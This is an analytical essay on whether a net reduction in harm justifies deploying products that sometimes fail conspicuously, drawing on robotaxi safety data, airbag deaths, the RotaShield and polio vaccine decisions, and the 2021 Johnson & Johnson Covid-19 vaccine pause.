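# Whether Lower Overall Risk Can Justify Deploying AI That Fails in Conspicuous Ways

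## The argument from overall safety

Governments decide whether companies may sell or operate products that can kill people, including medicines, medical devices, cars and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as robotaxis (taxis without a human driver), diagnostic software and chatbots. Nearly all of these products do some harm, but some also prevent harm, and a few appear to prevent much more than they cause. The net-safety argument is that authorities should allow such a product because it reduces total harm. Health officials and road-safety agencies have relied on this argument for decades. It now matters for AI because companies and regulators have pulled AI products after one salient failure, meaning a harm that is vivid and traceable to the product, whatever its share of total harm.

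Writing in Bloomberg, Zipper (2026) describes, with some skepticism, how people now argue for robotaxis. Waymo, the largest American operator, has said that its cars are "already making roads safer". The Economist concluded that robotaxis are almost certainly saving lives. Such claims lead easily to the view that a regulation which slows deployment is killing people, but many who accept the safety figures hesitate to accept that view.

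### Premises and arithmetic

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Without the product, the people it would affect suffer a certain amount of harm. This is the baseline.
2. With the product, they suffer less harm in total, counting the harm that the product itself causes.
3. A death counts the same whoever dies, and whether a product caused the death or merely failed to prevent it.
4. Authorities should permit whatever leads to less total harm.
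5. So authorities should permit the product.

The claims about the baseline and the total are factual, and counting could in principle settle them, but crash data cannot establish the moral claims that all deaths weigh the same and that authorities should minimize their number. A person can accept every figure a robotaxi company publishes and still hold that the company must not endanger pedestrians to protect passengers. A milder version of the argument treats lower total harm as a strong reason for permission that other reasons can outweigh. This version is easier to defend, but it needs further argument to reach the conclusion.

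The factual half reduces to one line:

harm prevented = exposure × (baseline rate − product rate)

Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven, doses given or conversations held. In the United States in 2024, road crashes killed 39,345 people over 3.3 trillion miles, or about 1.20 per 100 million miles, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. Cars 10 percent safer than that average would have a rate of 1.08. They would prevent 1.2 deaths over a billion miles, or about 3,900 a year if they did all American driving.

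Most of the problems with this argument come from the choice of baseline. The human average includes drunk drivers, 20-year-old cars and icy roads, and *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that it is unfair to compare this with a new robotaxi driving slowly on good roads in good weather. A poor baseline can also make the cars look too dangerous. Scanlon and colleagues describe a developer that first tested in parts of San Francisco where crashes were rarer than in the county as a whole, then launched commercially and moved into districts where the expected human crash rate was over 30 percent above the county's. A comparison with the county average would have made the cars look too safe during testing and too dangerous after launch. Baselines also change over time. The American road death rate in 1976 was 3.35 per 100 million miles, so a car only as safe as the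 average driver of that year would now be nearly three times as deadly as the traffic around it.

### One hundred saved, ten killed

Take an invented product that a million people use for a year. Without it, 200 of them would die. The product saves 100 of the 200. It also kills ten people, eight of whom would otherwise have lived and two of whom were going to die anyway. Deaths with the product come to 108: the ten it kills and 98 others whom it fails to save. The formula therefore gives 92 lives saved. (Subtracting ten from 100 gives 90, which is slightly too low, because two of the ten were already in the baseline.)

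Whether saving 92 lives on net is enough may depend on who the ten people killed by the product are. If nobody can tell in advance, each user's chance of dying falls from 200 in a million to 108 in a million, so each has a selfish reason to want the product. If instead all ten belong to a group of 20,000 small children, of whom two would have died without the product and none of whom it saves, the net saving is still 92 lives. But deaths among the children rise from two to 12, while everyone else's risk roughly halves. This is a risk transfer, a change that lowers total risk but raises the risk for particular people.

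Airbags came close to the second version. In November 1996 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 people, including 1,500 drivers. NHTSA had also identified 51 people killed by airbags: 19 drivers, a 98-year-old passenger and 31 children. Most of the children were unrestrained or in rear-facing infant seats, and braking before a fairly minor crash had left them close to the dashboard when the bag inflated. The agency projected that if every car and light truck had the airbags of the day, each year they would save about 2,300 drivers and 714 passengers aged 13 or over, and kill 128 children under 13.

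The argument above easily supports keeping airbags. NHTSA kept them, but it also changed them through two rounds of new rules, which Mueller describes in *Airbags*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The first encouraged manufacturers to reduce the force of inflation, beginning with 1998 models. The second required all passenger vehicles to have airbags that adjust to small occupants and child seats by 2007. NHTSA had confirmed 284 deaths related to frontal airbags by the start of 2008, 180 of them children, according to its *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008). Mueller reports that nearly 90 percent of the deaths occurred in vehicles built before 1998, and estimates that frontal airbags saved 70,059 lives through 2019.

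The argument compares a product with its absence, and the airbag case shows that this overlooks a better design that may be safer than either. The 1996 figures were a good reason not to ban airbags, but they didn't justify keeping the same design once engineers could build a gentler one.

### Two kinds of victim, two kinds of error

The airbag figures also come from different kinds of evidence. Investigators examined the 51 deaths case by case and could record a child's age and seat. Nobody can list the 1,664 people saved, because that number is an estimate, and a driver who survives a crash usually cannot tell whether the airbag saved them.

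Philosophers and economists distinguish identified victims, who are particular people known to have been harmed, from statistical victims, whose harm or rescue shows only as a change in a rate. Daniels's *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* gives the example of Jessica McClure, who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations. The statistical victims are the children who will fall into wells next year if no one caps the wells better. A victim can be identified without being named, like an injured passenger in a car on the corner. Experiments disagree about how strongly people favor identified victims when they give to charity, but however strong that preference is, harm to statistical victims is still visible only in a rate.

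The visibility of harm shapes what regulators get blamed for. A regulator can err by approving something harmful or by blocking something beneficial. Writers on drug policy usually call these Type I and Type II errors, as *Drug Evaluations* does, but a 2018 column in The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, reverses the numbering. According to the column, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a dangerous drug, the victims are visible, Congress may hold hearings and officials may lose their jobs. When the agency delays a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and their families never learn that a treatment could have helped. The column cites FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt, who said in 1974 that he could not find one case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a new drug.

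Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) likewise conclude that the FDA gives far too much weight to harms it causes by acting, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Organized patients can change this incentive. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* concedes that this happened with AIDS, when officials were criticized for holding back treatments.

Much of this criticism is based on officials' incentives, not on measurements of how many patients either error harms. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to calculate, for 25 of the deadliest diseases, how large a chance of approving an ineffective drug a regulator should accept if it weighed both errors by their harm to patients. The conventional limit is 2.5 percent. They arrived at 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and poorly treated,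 and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. By this reckoning the FDA is much too strict with drugs for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax with drugs for prostate cancer, so the critics have a good case about untreatable illness but a weaker one about drug approval in general.

### The RAND model

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for the American policy research organization RAND, is the best-known attempt to quantify the whole argument. It compares road deaths under three rules, which would let consumers buy automated cars once the cars are 10 percent, 75 percent, or 90 percent safer than the average human driver.

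*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model that uses assumptions entered by the user to estimate deaths in each year with and without automated cars. The inputs are growth in miles driven, changes in the safety of ordinary cars, how soon and how widely automated cars spread, their effect on the demand for travel, their safety at launch and later, and whether owners can upgrade cars already sold. Kalra and Groves state that the model does not predict any of these inputs.

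RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Kalra and Groves, compares early and delayed introduction of self-driving cars across 500 scenarios and sets out two of them. In one, cars 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and after 40 years account for 80 percent of miles driven in America. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, and they reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the near term in most of the 500 scenarios and in the long term in all of them. Waiting led to a similar number of deaths at best and more than half a million additional deaths at worst.

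Very little of this benefit comes from the initial 10 percent improvement in safety. At the 2016 toll of roughly 37,000 road deaths, cars that are 10 percent safer and cover, say, 5 percent of miles would prevent about 185 deaths a year, compared with about 26,600 for cars that are 90 percent safer and cover 80 percent of miles. The case for deploying early therefore depends on cars improving faster once many people are using them. Kalra and Groves considered the alternative, rapid improvement without wide deployment, and judged it implausible. That judgment looks less secure now that Waymo has reported lower crash rates than human drivers from a fleet that covers a tiny share of American miles.

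An earlier RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), warns that if the law requires only that cars be safer than the average driver, manufacturers may make them no safer than that. The steep improvement on which the 1.1 million figure depends might then never happen.

Public reaction also matters. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports a survey in which only 11 percent of respondents would ride in an automated car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life, and thought the right threshold probably lay between barely better and nearly perfect. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* mentions a temporary halt, in which the technology might get "put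 on ice for 20 years".

Rough arithmetic on RAND's two scenarios suggests that launching early would save more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance of a backlash exceeded about 47 percent. This assumes that a backlash would end automated driving for good before it had saved anyone, and that waiting carried no such risk. A 20-year freeze would be less damaging, because the cars would return at about the date of the delayed launch, with a similar result, provided that engineers could perfect them in the meantime. At least on these numbers, the risk of backlash weakens the case for launching early but does not overturn it. Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, when she did this work. RAND disclosed the connection and said that it had no influence on the report.

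### What a regulator or company can do

There are several options besides allowing a product or banning it, though public debate often overlooks them. They differ in who decides and in how easily the decision can be reversed. Usage varies between industries, but the following senses are common.

| Action | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Regulator | Permits sale or operation, often within limits |
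| Recall | Manufacturer, voluntarily or under orders | Repairs, replaces or collects units already in use |
| Pause | Company | Stops some or all operation for a time |
| Suspension | Regulator | Removes permission, usually until the company meets conditions |
| Withdrawal | Either | Ends availability with no set plan for return |

A car recall generally means a free repair, and many owners never come in for it. Mueller reports that of the 67 million vehicles manufacturers had recalled by 2022 over faulty Takata airbags, about 6 million still had the original part.

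The formula can also be used to estimate how many deaths a pause in deployment would cause. Suppose that a robotaxi fleet drives a million miles a week and is 90 percent safer than the average driver. Pausing it for four weeks would lead to about 0.04 additional expected deaths. If cars only 10 percent safer did all of the country's driving, a month without them would lead to more than 300 additional deaths. For a small fleet, then, a short pause directly causes almost no deaths, and anyone who says that the pause kills people must be relying on its effect on later adoption, which is much harder to estimate.

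### Two tests for a standard

If overall safety is to decide these matters, it has to be turned into a rule that is both legitimate and workable. A legitimate rule is one that authorities set in advance, base on independent evidence, and can justify to the people exposed to the risk. A workable rule is one that companies and regulators can test at reasonable cost, that accommodates product updates, and that specifies what happens after a failure. A rule can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. For example, a rule requiring zero deaths would be easy to justify to pedestrians but unworkable, because it would keep every car off the road.

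The obvious candidate, "safer than the average human driver", has difficulty with both. Authorities can write it down in advance, but independent evidence is scarce. American rules require operators of automated vehicles to report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate unless the company volunteers its mileage. As of December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of only one company that had done so, their own employer. They recommend that developers publish their benchmarks beforehand and open their data to independent researchers, which would make it harder to pick a flattering comparison after seeing the results. The rule is even harder to justify to those at risk if the remaining deaths fall on people who gain nothing from the product, as with the children in the front seat.

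Testing is the larger practical obstacle. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles should expect about one death, and the difference between none and two could easily be luck. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability on deaths and injuries, which could take existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years. If the software is updated in the meantime, the earlier miles may not reflect how the new version drives. The rule also doesn't settle whether a regulator should let a car back on the road after a fatal crash, when it may still be safer than the average driver.

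## Rotavirus, polio and Covid-19 vaccines: rare injuries and different decisions

Health officials have more experience with the net-safety argument in vaccination than anywhere else. A vaccine against a common disease may prevent thousands of serious illnesses while injuring a few children who would otherwise have stayed well. In 1999 American officials stopped recommending a rotavirus vaccine that would probably have prevented about two-thirds of deaths from the disease, yet for nearly four decades they recommended a polio vaccine that they knew paralyzed several people a year.

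### RotaShield, 1998 to 1999

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea, and almost every child catches it by age five. Before vaccination, it hospitalized about 55,000 young American children and killed 20 to 40 each year, according to estimates collected in the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011). The FDA licensed the first vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield, on August 31, 1998. In trials it had prevented 80 to 100 percent of severe cases.

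In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into the next, compared with one of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but Wyeth listed the condition on the package insert as a possible side effect, and government advisers asked for monitoring after the launch.

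By July 7, 1999, the national system that collects reports of illness after vaccination had received 15 reports of intussusception. All the infants recovered, though eight needed surgery and one lost seven inches of bowel. Infants had received roughly 1.5 million doses by June, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 cases would have occurred by chance in the week after a dose. The raw count therefore showed no excess, but doctors report only some of the cases they see, and 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of vaccination. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* also gives early figures from Minnesota and from a health plan in California. Both suggested a rate of about 300 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination, compared with a normal rate of about 50, but they were based on too few cases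 to be conclusive.

On July 16, the CDC advised doctors to postpone the vaccine until November. Rotavirus is a winter disease in most of the United States, and the season was four to six months away, so a summer pause would leave few infants unprotected during the season. As long as the pause was temporary, it would do very little harm, like a four-week halt to a small robotaxi fleet.

Larger studies confirmed the link between RotaShield and intussusception. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not, and found that vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop it three to seven days after the first dose. A second study, of 463,277 children, found that they were 30 times as likely to develop it in the same period. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, and CDC's vaccine advisory committee withdrew its recommendation the same month. *The Rotavirus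 Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 600,000 children had received the vaccine by then.

### Later estimates of the risk

The 37-fold increase applies only to a few days and to a rare condition, so the added risk per infant was small. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a 2004 review, estimated one extra case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. Two 2003 reassessments, which the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine cite, gave lower estimates of one per 10,000 to 32,000.

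Age at vaccination may be part of the explanation. Because RotaShield was new, doctors gave catch-up doses to many older infants. Simonsen, Viboud and colleagues (2005), in *More on RotaShield and Intussusception*, reanalyzed CDC's data and found that infants aged 90 days or more had received 38 percent of first doses but accounted for 80 percent of the cases that followed a first dose. A first dose was therefore about six and a half times as risky for an older infant as for a younger one. They projected one case per 11,000 to 16,000 infants if doctors kept to the recommended ages of two, four and six months, and one per 38,000 to 59,000 with two doses starting in the newborn period.

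These projections come from a model, and one of the paper's five authors, Albert Kapikian, had led the development of RotaShield. If the projections are right, officials in 1999 were in the same position as the road-safety regulator with airbags in 1996. They treated the decision as a choice between using the vaccine and not using it, when changing how doctors used it might have removed most of the harm. CDC's advisers reaffirmed the withdrawal in February 2002, three years before this analysis appeared.

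### Harms and benefits per million infants

In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine worked through the RotaShield decision as an exercise for the FDA, mostly using evidence that officials could have had in late 1999. It estimated that with the vaccine on the market, about 15 American children a year would die, ten from rotavirus and five or six from intussusception caused by the vaccine. Without the vaccine, about 30 would die, all from rotavirus. The committee also estimated that there would be about 18,300 cases a year serious enough for hospital care with the vaccine, compared with 55,000 without it.

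The table converts the committee's central figures into rates per million vaccinated infants and sets them beside a country where rotavirus kills many children.

| Per million vaccinated infants | United States | High-mortality country |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 7.5 | 5,000 |
| Share of those deaths prevented | 90% | 50% |
| Deaths prevented | 6.8 | 2,500 |
| Cases of intussusception caused | 143 | 143 |
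| Share of those cases that are fatal | 1.3% | 25% |
| Deaths caused | 1.9 | 36 |
| Net lives saved | 4.9 | 2,464 |

The second column's assumptions are deliberately unfavorable to the vaccine. *Rotavirus Vaccine and the News Media, 1987-2001*, by Danovaro-Holliday, Wood and LeBaron, gives the death rate of one child in 200 as the world average, so the worst-affected countries would have had more to gain. Fifty percent efficacy is the bottom of the range that later rotavirus vaccines achieved in African and Asian trials. Intussusception is far more often fatal where hospitals are distant. *Epidemiology of intussusception in infants less than one year of age* gives fatality rates of up to 25 to 33 percent in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, but only 3 percent at two large Ghanaian hospitals.

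In the United States the vaccine has a net benefit, but its margin in deaths disappears under unfavorable assumptions. If rotavirus kills only 20 children a year, the vaccine is 80 percent effective, one infant in 4,670 develops intussusception and 1.9 percent of those die, then the vaccine prevents 4.0 deaths per million infants and causes 4.1. Each of these values lies at the unfavorable end of the committee's range, and all four are unlikely to be true together. The benefit in hospital admissions is much less sensitive to these assumptions. On the central figures, the vaccine prevents about 12,400 admissions per million infants and causes 143.

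Children's risks also differ from the average. A child with attentive parents and a hospital nearby is less likely than others to die of dehydration, but still faces the vaccine's risk. On the central figures, any child whose chance of dying from rotavirus was below about 27 percent of the American average would have been more likely to die with the vaccine than without it. If there were many such children, universal vaccination shifted risk from children with poor access to care to children with good access, although it would still have spared most of the second group severe diarrhea.

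In the high-mortality country, the vaccine saves more children than it kills under any plausible adjustment. It would have to cause intussusception in one infant in 100, some 70 times the assumed rate, to kill as many as it saved. The natural rate of intussusception also varies by country. *Overview of the Development, Impacts, and Challenges of Live-Attenuated Oral Rotavirus Vaccines* gives a rate of 302 cases per 100,000 infants in Vietnam, about six times the American rate. If RotaShield multiplied a child's existing risk instead of adding a fixed amount, it might have caused over 800 cases per million there. Even if a quarter of those infants died, the vaccine would cause about 215 deaths per million, far fewer than the 2,500 it would prevent in a country with the death rate in the table.

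### Why American officials gave it up

CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives two reasons for the withdrawal. The first is that intussusception is serious and had occurred in healthy infants who would normally be at low risk. The second is a "perception" that oral rehydration (giving a sick child water with salts and sugar) could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus in the United States.

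The second reason makes the withdrawal look more justified than it was, because it assumes perfect use of oral rehydration rather than actual use. Parents and doctors already had the treatment in the 1990s but used it imperfectly, and 20 to 40 children a year still died. Better use might have saved many of them, and CDC's advisers called for more education of parents and doctors after the withdrawal.

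The committee's calculation left out public confidence in vaccination as a whole. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), a history based on meeting transcripts and interviews with six former CDC officials and advisers, concludes that concern for that confidence significantly shaped the decision. Several unrelated controversies were under way. A week before the suspension, federal officials and pediatricians had announced that a mercury-based preservative in other childhood vaccines could expose infants to more mercury than a federal limit allowed.

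Press coverage gave officials some cause for worry. Danovaro-Holliday and colleagues at CDC found 188 newspaper stories about the rotavirus vaccine from before the suspension. Two were negative, and none mentioned intussusception, although it was on the package insert. Of 90 stories in the following five and a half months, 77 percent were negative. Calls about rotavirus to a national vaccine hotline jumped in July, but calls about other vaccines did not, which is weak evidence against the fear that doubt about one vaccine would spread to the rest. Calls are a poor measure of whether parents vaccinate, though, and these came after officials had suspended the vaccine, so we can't tell from them how parents would have reacted if CDC had kept recommending it.

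By the committee's figures, withdrawing RotaShield would lead to about 15 additional deaths a year. Counting only deaths, withdrawal was worthwhile only if keeping the vaccine would have frightened enough parents away from other vaccines to cause at least as many. That is possible in a country with four million births a year, but nobody estimated it at the time. The 2004 CDC review nevertheless compares the suspension to John Snow's removal of the Broad Street pump handle during a cholera outbreak, and calls both "decisive, life-saving public health actions". On the direct count of deaths, that description is wrong, because the permanent withdrawal that followed probably led to more deaths from rotavirus than it prevented from intussusception.

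### Whether poorer countries should have used it

The American decision effectively decided the matter for other countries too, because Wyeth stopped making the vaccine. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, published in November 1999, notes that the decision might not suit places with a much heavier burden of disease. Worldwide, rotavirus was killing an estimated 600,000 young children a year.

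*Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* quotes Charles Weijer, a Canadian bioethicist, who called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard in places where one child in 200 died of rotavirus. In *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, Bhan and Green (2011) accept that withdrawing RotaShield was prudent in the United States but argue that failing to test and deploy it elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. They cite two principles of public health ethics, under which officials may impose some risk of harm if a program has been shown to work in the population concerned and if no other method would achieve the same end in a less morally objectionable way. They argue that whether a program meets these conditions depends on local circumstances, which the decision to withdraw the vaccine overlooked.

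There were serious reasons to hesitate. Nobody knew in 1999 how well the vaccine would work in the poorest countries, and later rotavirus vaccines worked much less well there. Many of those countries also had weak systems for detecting side effects, and parents far from a hospital could do little for an infant with an obstructed bowel. A health minister would have had to explain why local children were receiving a product that Americans had judged too dangerous for their own. The calculation above suggests that the medical objections were not strong enough, since it already assumes low effectiveness and high fatality. The political objection is harder to quantify, and it might have been decisive if parents had refused other vaccines as a result.

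"Millions" is probably too high. Bhan and Green use a figure of 500,000 deaths a year. A vaccine that prevented half of them would have saved 2.5 million children over a decade, but only if every child had received it from the first year. Countries adopted the replacement vaccines slowly, in large part because of their price. Five years after the first one reached the American market, 24 countries had added rotavirus vaccination to their national programs, and none was a low-income country. An estimate in the hundreds of thousands is easier to defend, and that loss is still thousands of times larger than any harm the withdrawal averted in the United States.

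### The replacement vaccines

Two new vaccines, RotaTeq from Merck and Rotarix from GlaxoSmithKline, became available in 2006, after a gap of about seven years. Because of RotaShield, each manufacturer had to run a trial with more than 60,000 infants. The World Health Organization (WHO) then wanted further trials in poorer countries and did not recommend rotavirus vaccination for all children worldwide until 2009.

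The large trials found no increase in intussusception, but they could exclude only a risk about as large as RotaShield's. About half of the infants received a placebo, so each trial vaccinated some 30,000. At one extra case per 10,000, three more infants would have fallen ill, most of them in the same week after a dose, and investigators might well have noticed. A risk several times smaller would have produced one extra case or none.

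A smaller risk emerged once millions of children had received the new vaccines. Studies in some high- and middle-income countries found one to six extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants, according to *Maintaining Momentum for Rotavirus Immunization in Africa during the COVID-19 Era*, while studies of Rotarix in African countries found none. *The Apparent Lack of the Risk of Intussusception Immediately After Rotavirus Vaccination*, a 2024 paper on Japan, also found no apparent increase. There was one extra case per 51,000 infants in Mexico and one per 68,000 in Brazil, where vaccination prevented about 80,000 hospital admissions and 1,300 deaths across the two countries. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* describes a model of 14 Latin American countries in which a year's vaccination prevents 4,124 deaths and causes ten.

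This time regulators kept the vaccines. An editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine on the Mexican and Brazilian results added that RotaShield's benefits would probably have outweighed its risks too. By 2020 more than 100 countries were vaccinating against rotavirus. Glass and colleagues note that RotaShield's disappearance also encouraged Indian manufacturers to enter the market, and they now sell vaccines for less than a dollar a dose. The withdrawal therefore contributed to safer and cheaper vaccines, but children suffered from RotaShield's absence in the intervening years.

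### Polio vaccines that caused polio

The government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, the first in America, on April 12, 1955. It contained virus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. Within two weeks, doctors reported paralysis in children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California manufacturer that had failed to kill all the virus in some batches. Cutter's vaccine permanently paralyzed 51 of the children who received it and killed five. It also started an outbreak that paralyzed another 113 people in their families and communities and killed five more, according to Paul Offit's 2005 history in the New England Journal of Medicine.

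This was a far worse failure than RotaShield's. Cutter recalled its vaccine on April 27, and in May the Surgeon General halted the whole program while government scientists inspected the other manufacturers. Vaccination resumed within weeks, under stricter rules for filtering the virus and testing batches. Polio had paralyzed more than 21,000 Americans in 1952. By 1965, with a second vaccine also in use, it was paralyzing fewer than 100 a year.

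That second vaccine, developed by Albert Sabin, contained live but weakened virus, and children swallowed it. It was cheap, needed no needle and gave strong protection in the gut, where the virus multiplies. It largely replaced Salk's vaccine in the United States during the 1960s. But in rare cases the weakened virus regained its strength and caused paralysis, sometimes in a parent or carer who had caught it from a vaccinated child. The CDC review gives a rate of one case per 750,000 to 1.2 million doses.

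This trade-off was easy to defend in the first years, but much harder after 1979, when wild poliovirus last spread within the United States. From then on the oral vaccine caused nearly all American polio, about eight cases a year, and its remaining benefit was protection against virus arriving from abroad. The injected vaccine could provide much of that protection without causing paralysis. Officials nevertheless kept the oral vaccine as the standard until 1997, when they moved to a mixed schedule. CDC's *ACIP Vote Regarding Routine Childhood Polio Vaccination Recommendations* (1999) records the advisory committee's decision to use only injected vaccine from 2000 to eliminate vaccine-caused paralysis. Countries where polio was still spreading, such as India in the 2000s, had good reason to keep using the oral vaccine.

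### The Johnson & Johnson pause of April 2021

Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid-19 vaccine came into use in the United States in March 2021. On April 13, when Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, the CDC and FDA recommended a pause. Six recipients, all women aged 18 to 48, had developed a rare combination of blood clots in the brain and low platelet counts, and one had died. The agencies wanted time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this kind worse.

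The FDA and CDC lifted the pause after ten days. By then they knew of 15 cases of the clotting disorder, all in women and three of them fatal, among almost eight million doses. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women under 50 would cause seven cases while preventing 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from Covid-19. In women of 50 or over, a million doses would cause one case and prevent 394 deaths. The FDA added a warning to the label, and the vaccine returned for all adults.

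Those estimates compare the vaccine with no vaccine. Compared with the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which protected at least as well and did not cause this disorder, it offered a young woman little added benefit unless she could not get or would not accept either. US agencies gradually adopted this second comparison. In December 2021, the CDC stated a preference for the other two vaccines. In May 2022, the FDA restricted Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to people who could not or would not take them, and its authorization ended in 2023.

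The effect of the pause on confidence is hard to isolate. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked at more than three million that week and then fell for months, which critics took as evidence that the pause had damaged confidence. But vaccinations would have fallen anyway, because the most eager people had already had their doses by mid-April. Johnson & Johnson had also supplied fewer than one dose in 20. Polling that month by KFF, an American health-policy research organization, found much less confidence in the safety of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine than in that of the other two. This fits a loss of trust in one product better than a general loss of trust in vaccination, as did the hotline calls in 1999.

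### What might explain the differences

| Vaccine | Disease in the United States | Alternative | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salk polio vaccine, 1955 | Tens of thousands of cases a year | Same vaccine from other manufacturers | Resumed within weeks |
| Oral polio vaccine after 1979 | No spread of wild virus | Injected vaccine | Kept for two decades |
| RotaShield, 1999 | 20 to 40 deaths a year | Rehydration, no other vaccine | Withdrawn |
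| Johnson & Johnson, 2021 | Hundreds of deaths a day | Two other vaccines | Resumed after ten days, later restricted |

The severity of the disease explains much of the difference between these decisions. Parents in 1955 were frightened of polio, while few American parents in 1999 had heard of rotavirus. Covid-19 was killing hundreds of people a day when the agencies allowed Johnson & Johnson's vaccine back into use. But severity cannot explain why officials kept using the oral polio vaccine for 20 years after the disease had stopped spreading.

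The availability of a safer substitute is a poor predictor of whether officials gave up a risky vaccine. If it were a good one, they would have dropped oral polio vaccine first, because it had a safer alternative, and RotaShield last, because it was the only rotavirus vaccine on the American market. However, the later restrictions on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine fit this explanation, and so does CDC's belief in oral rehydration as a treatment for rotavirus diarrhea.

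CDC stressed that RotaShield's recipients were healthy, but this also doesn't explain the different decisions, because nearly all vaccine recipients are healthy, including those who received the vaccines that officials kept. Recipients' health may explain why people accept less risk from a vaccine than from a cancer drug, and it increases the influence of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from not acting.

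The size of the risk matters less than it first appears. RotaShield injured about one in 10,000 infants, while oral polio vaccine paralyzed about one person per million doses. That is about a hundredfold difference, but nearly all the infants RotaShield injured recovered. At a fatality rate of 1.3 percent, it would have killed about one child in a million. RotaShield's injuries were much easier to detect, however. Fifteen cases of a distinctive illness within days of vaccination stood out after less than a year.

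Whether officials could separate the harm from the product better explains three of the four decisions. Cutter's error affected particular batches, and stricter testing could prevent another. The clots linked to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine occurred mainly in younger women, whom doctors could warn. In 1999, RotaShield appeared to have a common flaw, meaning a defect shared by every copy of a product. Nobody knew how it caused the obstruction, and the age pattern that might have offered a remedy was discovered only later. This explanation also fails for the longest-lasting decision, the continued use of oral polio vaccine, which had a common flaw too.

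For RotaShield, trust in the regulator is the explanation with the best direct evidence, because the participants themselves described it. But concern about trust can support different decisions. It led officials to abandon RotaShield, and in 2021 it was an argument both for pausing a Covid-19 vaccine, to prove that monitoring worked, and for resuming its use quickly.

The timing of these decisions may explain them better than any feature of the vaccines. On June 17, 1999, the day the advisory committee voted to end routine use of oral polio vaccine, CDC also alerted it to the first reports about RotaShield. Within about four months, the committee no longer recommended either vaccine for routine use. According to the 2004 CDC review, concern about vaccine safety was growing in the United States because vaccination had nearly eliminated the diseases it prevents. Parents who had never seen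 a child with polio saw only the vaccine's injuries. The oral vaccine's risk had seemed small in 1965, but by 1999 the vaccine was causing the only polio cases left in the country.

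## Paying people injured by vaccines

Even a vaccine that officials are right to keep will injure a few people, and saving many others does not help the injured. Since 1988 the United States has paid many of them through no-fault compensation, which does not require them to prove that anyone was negligent. In return, manufacturers are largely protected from lawsuits.

### The whooping-cough lawsuits

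The program grew out of a dispute over DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The pertussis component often caused fever and occasionally caused seizures. Some parents and doctors believed it also caused permanent brain damage, and a 1982 television documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, spread that belief. The Supreme Court later wrote in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* that families filed nine suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, supplies ran short and the CDC advised doctors to postpone booster doses.

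Later research largely cleared the vaccine of causing permanent brain damage. In 2006 geneticists examined 14 patients whose doctors had blamed the vaccine for their brain damage, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. So the lawsuits had endangered the supply of a valuable vaccine mostly over an injury it probably didn't cause.

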